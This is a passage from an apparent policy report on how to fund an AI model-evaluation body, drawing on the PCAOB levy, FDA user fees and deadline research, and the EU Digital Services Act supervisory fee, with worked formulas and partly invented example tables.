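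The SEC also approved a smaller budget for 2026, 9.4 per cent below that of 2025, and the fee fell by 18.4 per cent. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC, welcomed pay cuts of 52 per cent for the Board's chairman and 42 per cent for its other members (Atkins, 2026). He argued that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" and that control of the budget is a crucial check on the Board's considerable power over audit firms. He had voted against the Board's budget in 2007 over the same salaries.

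George Botic, then acting chair, defended the cuts in the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. He called the Board a cost-effective protection for investors but said it had to respect the companies and brokers that paid for it. The members adopted the budget unanimously, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). The vote came three weeks after the passback letter, so outsiders cannot tell how freely the members agreed. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reports that Botic expected the staff to fall from 864 to 817 during the year.

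Enforcement had already dropped from an unusually busy 2024. Disciplinary actions fell from 51 that year to 37 in 2025, and penalties in cases about audits fell from $35.5 million to $17.6 million, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Both 2025 figures were still above the averages for 2020 to 2024, which were 36 actions and $13.7 million in penalties. The Board finished most of the 2025 cases before Williams left, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026), so these figures are weak evidence about the new leadership.

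The new Board's decisions are better evidence of a change in direction. In June 2026 it proposed to withdraw some of the quality control standards adopted in 2024, including a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to assess their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The Board's new five-year plan focuses enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. Its investigators may therefore pay less attention to careless audits that have not yet cost anybody money. An AI auditor's worst mistakes might cause no financial damage until an accident happened.

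The SEC may also take over some of the Board's cases. In March 2026 it advertised jobs in a new group that will investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) interprets this as a possible sign that the SEC will replace the Board as the main enforcer. A practical argument for the change is that the SEC, unlike the Board, is not legally required to keep its investigations secret until they end. The SEC's chief accountant says audit firms drag out the Board's investigations to postpone bad publicity.

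The Board was still operating at the end of 2026. On 30 September it won a case in a federal district court against two anonymous auditors who had challenged its disciplinary proceedings, according to Plotnick (2026) in *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*. In November it divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units. One is called the Super Intelligence Unit, according to Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*. The Board also approved a $350 million budget for 2027, about 12 per cent below that of 2025. The SEC still had to approve the budget as of 23 November, according to Umesh (2026) in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

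None of this required the companies that pay the fee to withhold it. The levy protected the Board from non-payment, but the SEC kept control of the Board's budget and leaders.

### A $100 million levy on AI developers

Kalkar and colleagues take the PCAOB fee as a model for their compulsory pool. They argue that developers should pay because they know most about the risks they create, profit from the products and may otherwise spend too little on understanding the dangers. But the PCAOB's formula does not transfer directly. Market value is a poor base for an AI levy because Google's value includes its search business, and a privately owned developer has only the valuations that investors accept in funding rounds. Revenue from AI is the simplest replacement:

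fᵢ = $100 million × Rᵢ / Σ Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is a developer's yearly AI revenue and Σ Rⱼ the total for all developers that pay.

Public figures for Rᵢ were rough and unaudited in 2026. Reuters reported on 17 August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported on 29 September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Both are run rates, which project recent sales over a full year, so a fast-growing company's revenue over the past twelve months is usually much lower than its run rate. Large technology companies earn much of their AI income through other products, so comparable figures for them are hard to find.

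The table therefore adds two invented developers, one a large technology company and the other a company that publishes its models' weights. Each developer's share of training compute, the total calculation used to train models in a year, is also invented, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

| Developer | AI revenue | Charge by revenue | As a share of revenue | Assumed share of training compute | Charge by compute | As a share of revenue |
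|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $70 billion (unaudited) | $35.0 million | 0.05% | 30% | $30 million | 0.043% |
| Anthropic | $65 billion (unaudited) | $32.5 million | 0.05% | 25% | $25 million | 0.038% |
| Large technology company | $60 billion (invented) | $30.0 million | 0.05% | 35% | $35 million | 0.058% |
| Open-weight developer | $5 billion (invented) | $2.5 million | 0.05% | 10% | $10 million | 0.2% |

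Under the revenue formula, every developer pays 50 cents for every $1,000 of sales. A charge that small is unlikely to make a company raise its prices or leave the country. Charging by compute shifts the burden towards developers that train a lot and sell little. The open-weight developer's bill quadruples, but it is still only $2 for every $1,000 of sales.

The definition of revenue would matter more to developers than the rate. A press report in mid-August put OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion. If the body used $40 billion instead of $70 billion and left the other entries unchanged, OpenAI's charge would fall to $23.5 million and Anthropic's would rise to $38.2 million, so each developer would have a reason to dispute its rivals' revenue figures as well as its own. Developers might also count sales through cloud companies differently, with one including the customer's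 full payment and another only what remains after the cloud company's cut. The law would need to set one definition of revenue and require audited figures. A charge capped by profit, like the European Union's fee on large platforms, could collect very little from developers that are losing money.

An AI body would also lack the protection the PCAOB gets from having many payers. By the measure used earlier for FINRA, the effective number of payers under the revenue formula is about 3.1. If the largest went bankrupt before paying, the body would lose more than a third of its income for the year. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want companies to pay in advance and the law to provide for reserves, refunds and insolvent payers.

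### What each base misses

A revenue levy misses dangerous work that does not produce sales. A start-up might train a frontier model before it has any customers, and an established developer might keep its most capable model for its own research. A company that publishes weights for free earns nothing when somebody runs the model on a cloud company's computers, and the cloud company may earn more from the model than the developer does. An advertising company can use AI to choose what people see without charging anybody for the AI.

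Training compute captures most of these cases, but only if the body can measure it. Developers don't publish yearly totals, so officials would have to check training records against chip purchases, cloud bills or electricity use. The law would also have to settle whether failed experiments count. If only the final training run counted, a developer could do most of its work in earlier runs and pay little.

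Training compute also becomes a weaker guide to danger as methods improve. A company can give somebody else's open-weight model new abilities with a small amount of extra training, or train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Both produce capable systems at a fraction of the original cost. Letting a model calculate for longer before it answers can also make it more capable without adding to training compute.

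Each base would miss some foreign developers. An American levy on domestic sales could reach a Chinese company that sells access to customers in the United States, even if it trained the model in China. A compute levy could reach the same company if it rented American data centres, but calculations on its own chips in China would be hard to count. Neither levy would collect anything from a foreign developer that trains abroad and gives its weights away. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, could partly escape both levies this way.

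Congress could, for example, base half of the charge on revenue and half on compute. The open-weight developer in the example would then pay $6.25 million and OpenAI $32.5 million, and only a developer with both low revenue and low compute would get a small bill. A further charge on cloud companies that host models for American customers would also raise some money from the use of free foreign models.

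The body could also test models whose developers pay nothing, as the PCAOB oversees the auditors of companies too small to owe its fee. Evaluators can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission, though they would not see its training records. American developers would then pay for tests of their foreign competitors' products. They might accept this more readily than rules that left those products untested.

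## User fees at the US drug regulator

Unlike the PCAOB, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets much of its money directly from the companies it judges. A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new medicine, and drug makers' fees cover most of the cost of that decision. An AI body that charged developers for testing their models before release would be in a similar position.

### What drug makers pay

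From the 1970s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to review drugs it eventually approved. The average review lasted 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Companies lost sales while their patents ran down, and patients waited for treatment. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug makers fees and use the money to hire more reviewers.

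A company pays once when it applies for approval and then every year for each product on the market. For the financial year that ended in September 2025, RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, gives $4.3 million for an application with clinical data and just over $400,000 for a product. The law fixes the total revenue by formula before the FDA sets either fee, and 80 per cent of it comes from the yearly charge:

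f = 0.8 × T / N

Here f is the fee per product, T is the target revenue ($1.479 billion in 2025) and N is the number of products on which the FDA expects to collect the fee. A new approval raises N, which lowers the next year's fee per product slightly but leaves the FDA's planned income unchanged, so the FDA can't enlarge its budget by approving more drugs. The yearly charge works much like a levy, because companies owe it whether or not they have an application under review.

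Fees paid for 77 per cent of the $1.76 billion spent on drug review in 2025, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. In 2008 they paid for about half of the $680 million spent, as KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported at the time.

Congress lets the FDA spend the fees only if it also spends at least as much tax money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The minimum for 2025 was $148.0 million × 1.9436, or $287.6 million, and the FDA spent $399.0 million. This rule stops legislators from simply replacing taxes with fees. But the minimum rises only with prices, not with the workload, so the industry's share could grow for decades without the FDA breaking the rule. By 2025 the minimum equalled just 16 per cent of total spending.

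### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In return for the money, the FDA promised to decide on 90 per cent of applications by a set date. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which could significantly improve on existing treatments, and ten months (originally twelve) for most others. The FDA can meet a deadline by either approving or refusing a drug. If the decision is late, the drug stays off the market until the FDA makes it.

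No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines. The agency is under pressure to meet them because its authority to charge user fees expires every five years. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) note in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that missing deadlines puts tens of millions of dollars for staff at risk.

Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that lists what the agency will do with the next five years of fees. FDA minutes of the latest talks describe the two sides proposing and accepting changes to the wording of individual passages. The FDA consults consumer groups but does not negotiate the text with them. According to the FDA (2026), these groups heard an overview of the proposed agreement at a meeting in April 2026 and raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data.

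The industry's requests now reach well beyond deadlines. The letter for 2023 to 2027 was 71 pages long, and Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII's Big Commitments* calls the trend "goal inflation". For submissions received in the 2024 financial year, the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* counts 3,691 actions under review goals and 12,770 under procedural goals, such as arranging meetings with companies and answering their questions. The FDA met all ten review goals and 25 of the 32 procedural goals. Payers who negotiate such goals influence how reviewers spend their time, even if they never ask the agency to approve a particular drug.

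### Faster reviews

The average review time fell to 19 months by 2001, according to KFF Health News. Much of the drop may have come from having more reviewers. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that review times fell as the FDA's staff grew, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid the staff. Congress could perhaps have achieved the same speed with tax money and no commitment letter.

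Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under the Act had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of 56,000 years at the very most. A deadline can therefore let some unsafe drugs through and still do more good than harm. An AI body could not assume that speed would do more good than harm, because delaying a chatbot by a month rarely causes a death and a dangerous model can hurt people who never used it.

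### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the best-known study of the deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They examined new drugs approved between 1950 and 2005 and found that, after the Act, approvals clustered in the weeks before the deadline. They also compared the later safety records of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those of drugs approved at other times.

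According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers and sent the journal a letter disputing them. In July 2008 Carpenter's team published a corrected analysis that still found a link. The longer 2011 study covered drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. The table shows how the odds of each event differed for drugs approved just before the deadline.

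| Later event | Original 2008 study | 2011 study |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times the odds | 6.9 times the odds |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | 4.4 times | 3.3 times |
| Maker stops selling a form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

These ratios make the difference in risk sound larger than it would be. If, for illustration, 2 per cent of other drugs were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean a withdrawal rate of about 10 per cent. The estimate is also imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The original study's 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

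The evidence on timing is much firmer. Carpenter and colleagues calculated the monthly approval rate among drugs still under review. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the rate in the sixth month was eight times that in the fourth, and it then dropped nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the Act, the rate had been lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, approvals shifted towards the tenth month. These patterns are hard to explain without the deadlines.

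Researchers still dispute whether the hurry made drugs less safe. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2011 study contained data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Lanthier and Nardinelli had signed the FDA's letter in 2008, so both sides were defending earlier positions.

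Another explanation is that reviewers approve straightforward drugs early and need the full period for difficult ones, so drugs approved near the deadline could have more problems even if nobody rushed. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, said in 2008 that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma. The remaining drugs are a small and possibly unusual comparison group. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the rush may instead cause problems in the final stage, when reviewers settle the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks.

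*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found similar bunching around dates that nobody negotiated. Regulators around the world approved more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6 per cent of approvals came in December, which has about 8.5 per cent of the year's days. Drugs approved just before these dates were linked to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. Drugs that are harder to review may again explain some of the pattern. But if the link is causal, regulators can rush at the expense of safety even when no payer has set a deadline.

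### Dependence on the money and control of the targets

Critics of the FDA's user fees often conflate two problems. Depending on the industry's money may make the agency reluctant to refuse the industry's products, and negotiating targets with the industry may lead it to concentrate on what those targets measure, usually speed. Either problem can exist without the other, since Congress could set a tight deadline for a tax-funded agency, or fund an agency from fees without giving the companies that pay them a say in its goals.

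The deadline studies can show only the effect of the review targets, not of the fees, because they compare drugs that the FDA reviewed under the same fee system. If the fees made reviewers lenient towards every applicant, drugs approved in the fourth month would be affected as much as those approved in the tenth, and the comparison would not reveal it.

Research on approval standards comes closer to testing the effect of the fees. In 2020 Jonathan Darrow, Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim reported that the share of newly approved drugs with at least two pivotal trials, the main trials meant to show that a drug works, fell from 81 per cent in 1995 to 1997 to 53 per cent in 2015 to 2017. Fees grew greatly over the same period, but so did the number of drugs for rare diseases, for which large trials are difficult. Congress had also confirmed in 1997 that one good trial with supporting evidence could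 be enough. The decline is consistent with capture by the companies that pay the fees, but the data do not show that fees caused it.

There is strong evidence that targets affect when regulators make decisions, suggestive evidence that they harm safety, and weak evidence that fees alone lower standards. The fee design offers some protection because no single company can withhold its payment if the FDA refuses its drug. The industry has the most influence when the fees come up for renewal, because the FDA then needs a new law to keep most of its drug-review budget, which puts pressure on it to meet the targets.

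### The 2027 renewal

On 14 August 2026, the FDA published a proposed commitment letter for the next renewal, which covers the 2028 to 2032 financial years (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). The letter followed more than a year of negotiation with industry, and the FDA must send Congress a final version by 15 January 2027 (Akin, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*). Congress decides the final terms (Holland & Knight, 2026). Without a new law, the FDA's authority to collect the fees will expire on 30 September 2027.

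The proposal generally keeps the existing review deadlines, according to HMP Global Learning Network. It would let the FDA extend a deadline once at its discretion, which could relieve some of the pressure just before it. BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association that describes itself as a "lead industry negotiator", supports the agreement.

The government brought its own priorities to the talks. In July 2025 Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, said he would like lower fees to help small companies and individual inventors. *PDUFA VIII* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the two sides were discussing "America First" fee incentives. An administration can try to use a safety regulator's fees for industrial policy. Officials who set an AI body's fees could similarly offer discounts to developers that build data centres at home.

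### Staff cuts in 2025

The FDA's recent experience also tests the claim that fees protect a regulator from politicians. In March 2025 the US health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, but promised to spare drug reviewers. Gingery (2026), in *US FDA Layoffs Did Not Curtail Some PDUFA Spending*, notes that payroll costs under the fee programme rose that year from $918 million to $972 million, despite layoffs and voluntary departures.

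Total staffing for drug review, including staff paid from taxes, rose from 5,001 to 5,153 full-time equivalents. But this figure measures paid hours over the whole year, so it only partly reflects mid-year departures. Staffing at the FDA's main drug centre fell slightly, from 3,528 to 3,487, while the number attributed to headquarters rose from 288 to 411. The centre had hired only one of the four additional reviewers that the fee formula was meant to fund.

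The FDA spent about 8 per cent less than its target revenue, and its unspent fees grew from $297 million to $414 million. It attributes the fall in spending to a one-time reduction in some operating costs, so staff cuts may not explain all of it. Still, fees could not make the administration keep or hire staff. American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* warns that recent turnover puts the new commitments at risk because they depend on experienced reviewers.

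Congress can also interrupt the income because the fees, unlike the PCAOB's levy, need its authorisation in each year's budget. During the government shutdown in autumn 2025, the FDA could keep reviewing drugs with saved fees but could not accept new applications that required a fee. The FDA could also lose the use of the fees if a hostile government cut tax spending on drug review by more than about 28 per cent from its 2025 level, because that spending would then be below the required minimum.

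### A fixed number of days for an AI model

An AI body would have far less time than the FDA. Hassabis's plan allows at most 30 days, or about 21 working days. Evaluators often need 20, so losing two days to broken access would use up the margin.

The workload would also be uneven. The average number of reviews in progress is

L = λ × W

where λ is the number of models submitted each year and W the length of a review in years. If six developers each submit a model every two months, λ is 36, and with 30-day reviews L is about 3. But developers often launch in response to one another. If all six submit in the same week, a team with enough staff for three reviews has to halve the work on each model or miss its deadlines. A body that loses money or political support when it is late will be tempted to halve the work.

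A law could reduce this temptation by starting the review period only when the developer has supplied the final model, the necessary records and working access. The FDA does something similar when it refuses to accept an incomplete application. If the body finds a serious danger or the developer changes the model, it should also be able to extend the review without first asking the companies that fund it.

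What happens when the evaluator misses the deadline matters even more. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Congress changed the law in 1962 to require approval. If an AI law allowed release whenever the period expired, a developer could benefit from answering slowly or from an overloaded evaluator. If it required approval, an understaffed body could keep a safe model off the market for months, and whoever controlled its staffing could use delays to hurt developers. A short extension, followed by a public official's decision that could be appealed, would limit both risks.

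Developers should be able to comment on the targets, since they know what makes testing slow. But if they negotiate the targets as a condition of renewing the fees, the targets will probably favor speed over aims that are harder to measure. Legislators could set the review period themselves and require the body to report how often later tests or accidents reveal a danger it missed. If the fee did not expire every five years, developers would also have fewer chances to renegotiate.

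Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading drug approvals more evenly over time, or holding some approvals from busy periods for a second review before they become final. An AI body could do the same with models it clears in a rush. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the second review could happen after release, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw access. Open-weight models would need the extra testing before release, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights.

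## The European Union's supervisory fee on large platforms

The European Commission, the EU's executive, directly supervises the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 43 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on illegal and harmful online content, requires it to charge them an annual fee to cover the cost. Unlike the FDA's user fees, this fee does not expire, so the companies cannot bargain over targets in return for its renewal.

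The fee applies to services that the Commission has designated as "very large", which means that at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use them each month. There were 28 such services by August 2026, according to *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026). The Commission designated ChatGPT that month because it can search the web, which makes it a search engine under the DSA. The fee therefore now applies to OpenAI, a frontier AI developer, though for its search service and not for its models.

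### How the Commission divides the bill

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the method. The Commission first estimates what supervision will cost in the following year. It then divides that sum among the services:

bᵢ = C × UᵢTᵢ / Σ UⱼTⱼ

Here bᵢ is the basic amount for service i, C is the estimated cost and T is the fraction of the year for which the designation applied. U is 1 for a service with 45 to 54.9 million monthly users in the EU and rises by 0.2 for every further 10 million. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) also reports 57.2 million users for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox, which were designated on the same day as ChatGPT. ChatGPT's coefficient would be 3.2, Reddit's 1.2 and Roblox's 1.

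A company with several designated services adds up their basic amounts. The total may not exceed 0.05 per cent of the company's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. If its corporate group publishes consolidated accounts, the Commission uses the whole group's profit. Other companies cover any amount above the cap. A company that fails to hand over its accounts loses the cap, so it cannot lower its fee by hiding its profit.

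The Commission publishes its cost estimate by 30 June, sends each company a provisional bill by 30 September and allows two weeks for comments. It must issue the final decision by 30 November, and companies must pay by the end of December, before the year in which the Commission will spend the money. A company that pays late owes interest at the European Central Bank's rate plus 3.5 percentage points.

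The first fees, in 2023, came to €45.2 million. Google's parent company Alphabet owed €22.1 million, Meta €11 million and TikTok €3.9 million, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Meta european union digital services act monitoring compliance charge challenge*, which cites Bloomberg. If these press figures are right, three companies paid 82 per cent of the total, and the effective number of payers was a little over three. The total rose to €58.2 million in 2024 (Euronews, 2025) and fell to €54.8 million in 2025.

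### What a cap on profit does

Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* reports that X, Amazon and Snapchat owed almost nothing at first because they had made little or no profit. The Commission still counted their users when it estimated its workload, so profitable companies paid for supervising the three platforms.

In an invented example of how the gap moves from one company to another, four companies share a bill of €50 million. Their coefficients add up to 20, so each unit of U costs €2.5 million.

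| Company | Coefficient | Profit | Share by users | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and video company | 10 | €80 billion | €25.0 million | €40 million | €33.0 million |
| Social media company | 6 | €32 billion | €15.0 million | €16 million | €16.0 million |
| AI developer | 3 | Loss | €7.5 million | €0 | €0 |
| Online shop | 1 | €2 billion | €2.5 million | €1 million | €1.0 million |

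The AI developer pays nothing and the shop pays €1 million, which leaves €9 million uncovered. The Commission splits this between the search company and the social media company in the ratio 10 to 6. This would bring the social media company's bill to €18.4 million, but its cap is €16 million, so the search company also pays the remaining €2.4 million. The search company therefore pays two thirds of the total, although it has only half the weighted users. If it had also reached its cap, the formula could not have raised the full €50 million.

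Meta may already have reached the cap. It reported a net profit of $23.2 billion for 2022, and 0.05 per cent of that is $11.6 million, or about €11 million at that year's average exchange rate, which matches its reported fee for 2023. If so, the cap protected Meta from paying for loss-making rivals that year, but its profits have since grown, which raises its cap. In The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025), a Meta spokesperson complains that loss-making companies pay nothing, even if they have many users or need more supervision, and leave others with a disproportionate share.

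The cap has a reasonable purpose. It stops the Commission from charging a company more than it can afford, and it keeps the bill tiny for the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. It also limits how far the Commission can expand at the companies' expense.

The cap would be a serious flaw for AI. A developer that spends all its income on training larger models reports no profit, so it would pay nothing in the years when it most needed supervision. The AI developer in the example would need a yearly profit of €15 billion to owe the full €7.5 million. ChatGPT's first full-year fee falls due at the end of 2027 and will depend on OpenAI's accounts for 2026. If those accounts show a loss, OpenAI will owe nothing, however many people use ChatGPT.

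The cap would also make it practically impossible to raise the $100 million levy sketched earlier for a body like the PCAOB. With a cap of 0.05 per cent of profit, developers with a combined revenue of $200 billion could owe the full amount only if they had no costs. At a profit margin of 20 per cent, they could together owe at most $20 million. Google could end up paying for the supervision of its loss-making competitors, which would give it a grievance and make it the source of a large share of the budget.

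Legislators could instead base the cap on revenue, or set a minimum fee for every developer above a certain size. A start-up with little revenue would still owe little under a revenue cap. A few million euros is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing, even if it loses money.

### What the fee paid for

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) accounts for the fees that the companies paid in 2024 for supervision in 2025. The Commission had expected to spend €58.2 million but spent €42.6 million. About half went on staff. The largest outside payment, €5 million, went to the EU's intellectual property office for expertise on counterfeits and similar risks, and €1 million went to the Commission's centre for studying algorithms.

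The equivalent of about 138 full-time staff worked on tasks covered by the fee in 2025. The Commission recruited 80 people for DSA work that year, but later than planned, and the delay accounts for about half of the €15.7 million left over. METR also found, with its donations, that money can arrive faster than qualified people can be hired. The Commission must subtract the surplus from the estimate for 2027, which returns the money to the companies through a lower bill. Until then, the Commission has free use of more than a quarter of what it collected.

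The fee may pay only for tasks that the DSA lists, mainly the supervision of very large services. The Commission paid for other DSA work, such as general guidance and monitoring of national laws, with €3.6 million from the ordinary EU budget. This limit keeps the companies from financing the Commission's wider policy work. It also means the Commission could not spend ChatGPT's fee on testing whether OpenAI's models can help someone build a weapon.

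With this staff and money, the Commission sent more than 80 requests for information in 2025 and issued seven preliminary findings against platforms. In December it imposed the first fine under the DSA, €120 million on X. The Commission is supervising actively, but nobody has measured whether the platforms became safer, and these figures cannot be used to separate the effect of the supervisory fee from that of the Commission's legal powers.

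### The Meta and TikTok judgments

Meta and TikTok sued over their first bills. The dispute began with how the Commission counted users. Platforms report their own numbers, but their definitions of a user differ. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* notes that many count only people who stay for a minimum time, from 3 to 45 seconds. A platform that chose 45 seconds would report fewer users and pay less. The Commission therefore applied one method to all platforms, using data from the analytics firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb, according to Kancelaria Skarbiec's *The European Court of Justice Invalidates Digital Platform Supervisory Fee Decisions*.

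On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had attached its counting method to each company's individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on the judgments, explains that the method was an essential part of the fee and so had to be set out in a delegated act, a general regulation the Commission adopts under powers given by the legislature.

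The difference affects who can check the Commission. Before it adopts a delegated act under the DSA, it must consult experts from every member state, and the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, can block the result. None of them had a say when the method was an annex to a fee bill. The Commission also investigates the companies it charges, so if it could have rewritten the method in each year's decisions, it could have discreetly raised or lowered what they paid.

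The companies' victory was limited, because the court found no error in their duty to pay and kept the annulled decisions in force for the time being, so the Commission did not have to return the money. According to de la Vega (2025), in *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*, the judges also accepted a common counting method and the use of outside data. They did not decide whether the cap should depend on the profit of the whole group. If a later court bases it only on the profit of the subsidiary that runs the service, a company could reduce its fee by booking profits elsewhere.

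The court gave the Commission up to 12 months from the day the judgments become final to adopt a proper method. A spokesperson said at the time that the Commission would use those months to write a delegated act. Instead, on 20 November 2025, it appealed against the Meta judgment to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*), and it appealed against the TikTok judgment the same day. The judgments are not final while the appeals continue, so the 12 months had not begun when the Commission reported on the cases at the end of March 2026.

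By then there were eleven cases about the fee. Besides the two appeals, Google, Meta and TikTok had challenged their 2024 bills, and the same three had challenged the 2025 bills together with Amazon, the fashion retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat. According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026), the companies in the new cases dispute both the use of group profits and the way the Commission counts users. Every company still paid its 2025 fee on time. Making the fee compulsory and charging interest on late payment evidently kept money coming in while the largest payers fought the fee in court. An AI levy could face similar lawsuits, and developers would have fewer grounds to challenge it if the law set out the formula in full.

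### How the EU pays for the supervision of AI models

The Commission has not extended the fee to its other digital laws. In July 2025 its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said there was no proposal for one under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has no equivalent of Article 43 either.

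Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Office is funded from the EU budget, partly through the Digital Europe Programme. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on research funding, support for European AI companies and other tasks unrelated to supervision. The Office does not depend on developers' profits or goodwill, but it has to compete for money with the EU's other activities.

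The Office's powers are much stronger than its finances. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and access to a model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer has no say in who examines it and cannot refuse the evaluation, which avoids the main weakness of the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed with their evaluators.

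The AI Office also hires outside evaluators. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These evaluators depend on the Commission, not the developers, for further contracts. However, €9 million is far too little to fund continuous audits of every leading developer.

Pay is another obstacle. In 2025, a contract staff member cost the Commission about €127,000 on average, including office space and IT, and a permanent official or temporary agent cost about €238,000. Both figures are far below the $1 million a year that Thomas expects a good engineer to cost. A fee would not solve this by itself, because the Commission's pay scales would still apply. It could pay for more outside contracts, but the Office needs its own experts to choose contractors and judge their work.

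In November 2025 the Commission proposed one charge as part of a package of amendments to the AI Act. Companies would pay a user fee for the tests that certain high-risk AI systems must pass before sale, if the Commission carried out those tests. As proposed, the fee would not have covered the AI Office's continuous supervision of general-purpose models.

### The Commission as fee-setter, investigator and judge

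Under the DSA, the Commission decides which services count as very large, estimates its own costs, bills the companies, investigates them and fines them. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If the AI Office received a similar fee, the Commission would hold the same combination of powers over AI developers and also choose the evaluators.

The financial rules remove the most obvious incentive to fine platforms too heavily, because fines go into the general EU budget and not to the team that imposed them. Mediafax's *UE înăsprește regulile pentru ChatGPT, Reddit și Roblox* (2026) reports that the Commission fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress €550 million in July 2026, about 13 times what the fee-funded work cost in all of 2025. The fee is dedicated revenue, but it appears in the yearly EU budget, which Parliament and the Council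 adopt, and the Commission must publish how its actual spending compared with its estimate. The fee formula also gives the Commission little room to punish a particular company by raising its fee.

Political pressure is harder to exclude. The Commission conducts the EU's trade policy as well as its investigations, so a foreign government can make offers or threats in trade talks to seek leniency. CP24's *EU says 'ready to defend' X fine* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States asked to join X's court case against its fine, in support of X's owner, Elon Musk. That request was public and a court will decide it, but pressure during trade talks would be much harder to see. A separate EU agency with its own director, funded by the same fee, could investigate developers at a greater distance from such talks.

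Companies can challenge designations, fees and fines in court, and judges can cancel or reduce a fine. Only a court can order a platform to suspend its service, and only as a last resort. The Commission has won most of the disputes over designation. Zalando, Amazon and Stripchat lost in the General Court, though Zalando and Amazon have appealed. The Commission lost the dispute over the fee, which shows that judges do not always defer to it.

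But these checks mostly take effect after the Commission has acted. The decisions that the General Court annulled in September 2025 were almost two years old. Amazon persuaded a judge to suspend one of its duties while its case continued, but the Court of Justice overturned the suspension. A developer that the Commission ordered to withdraw a model could face a similar wait, and might win its case only after the model was obsolete.

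## National institutes funded from general taxation in the UK and the US

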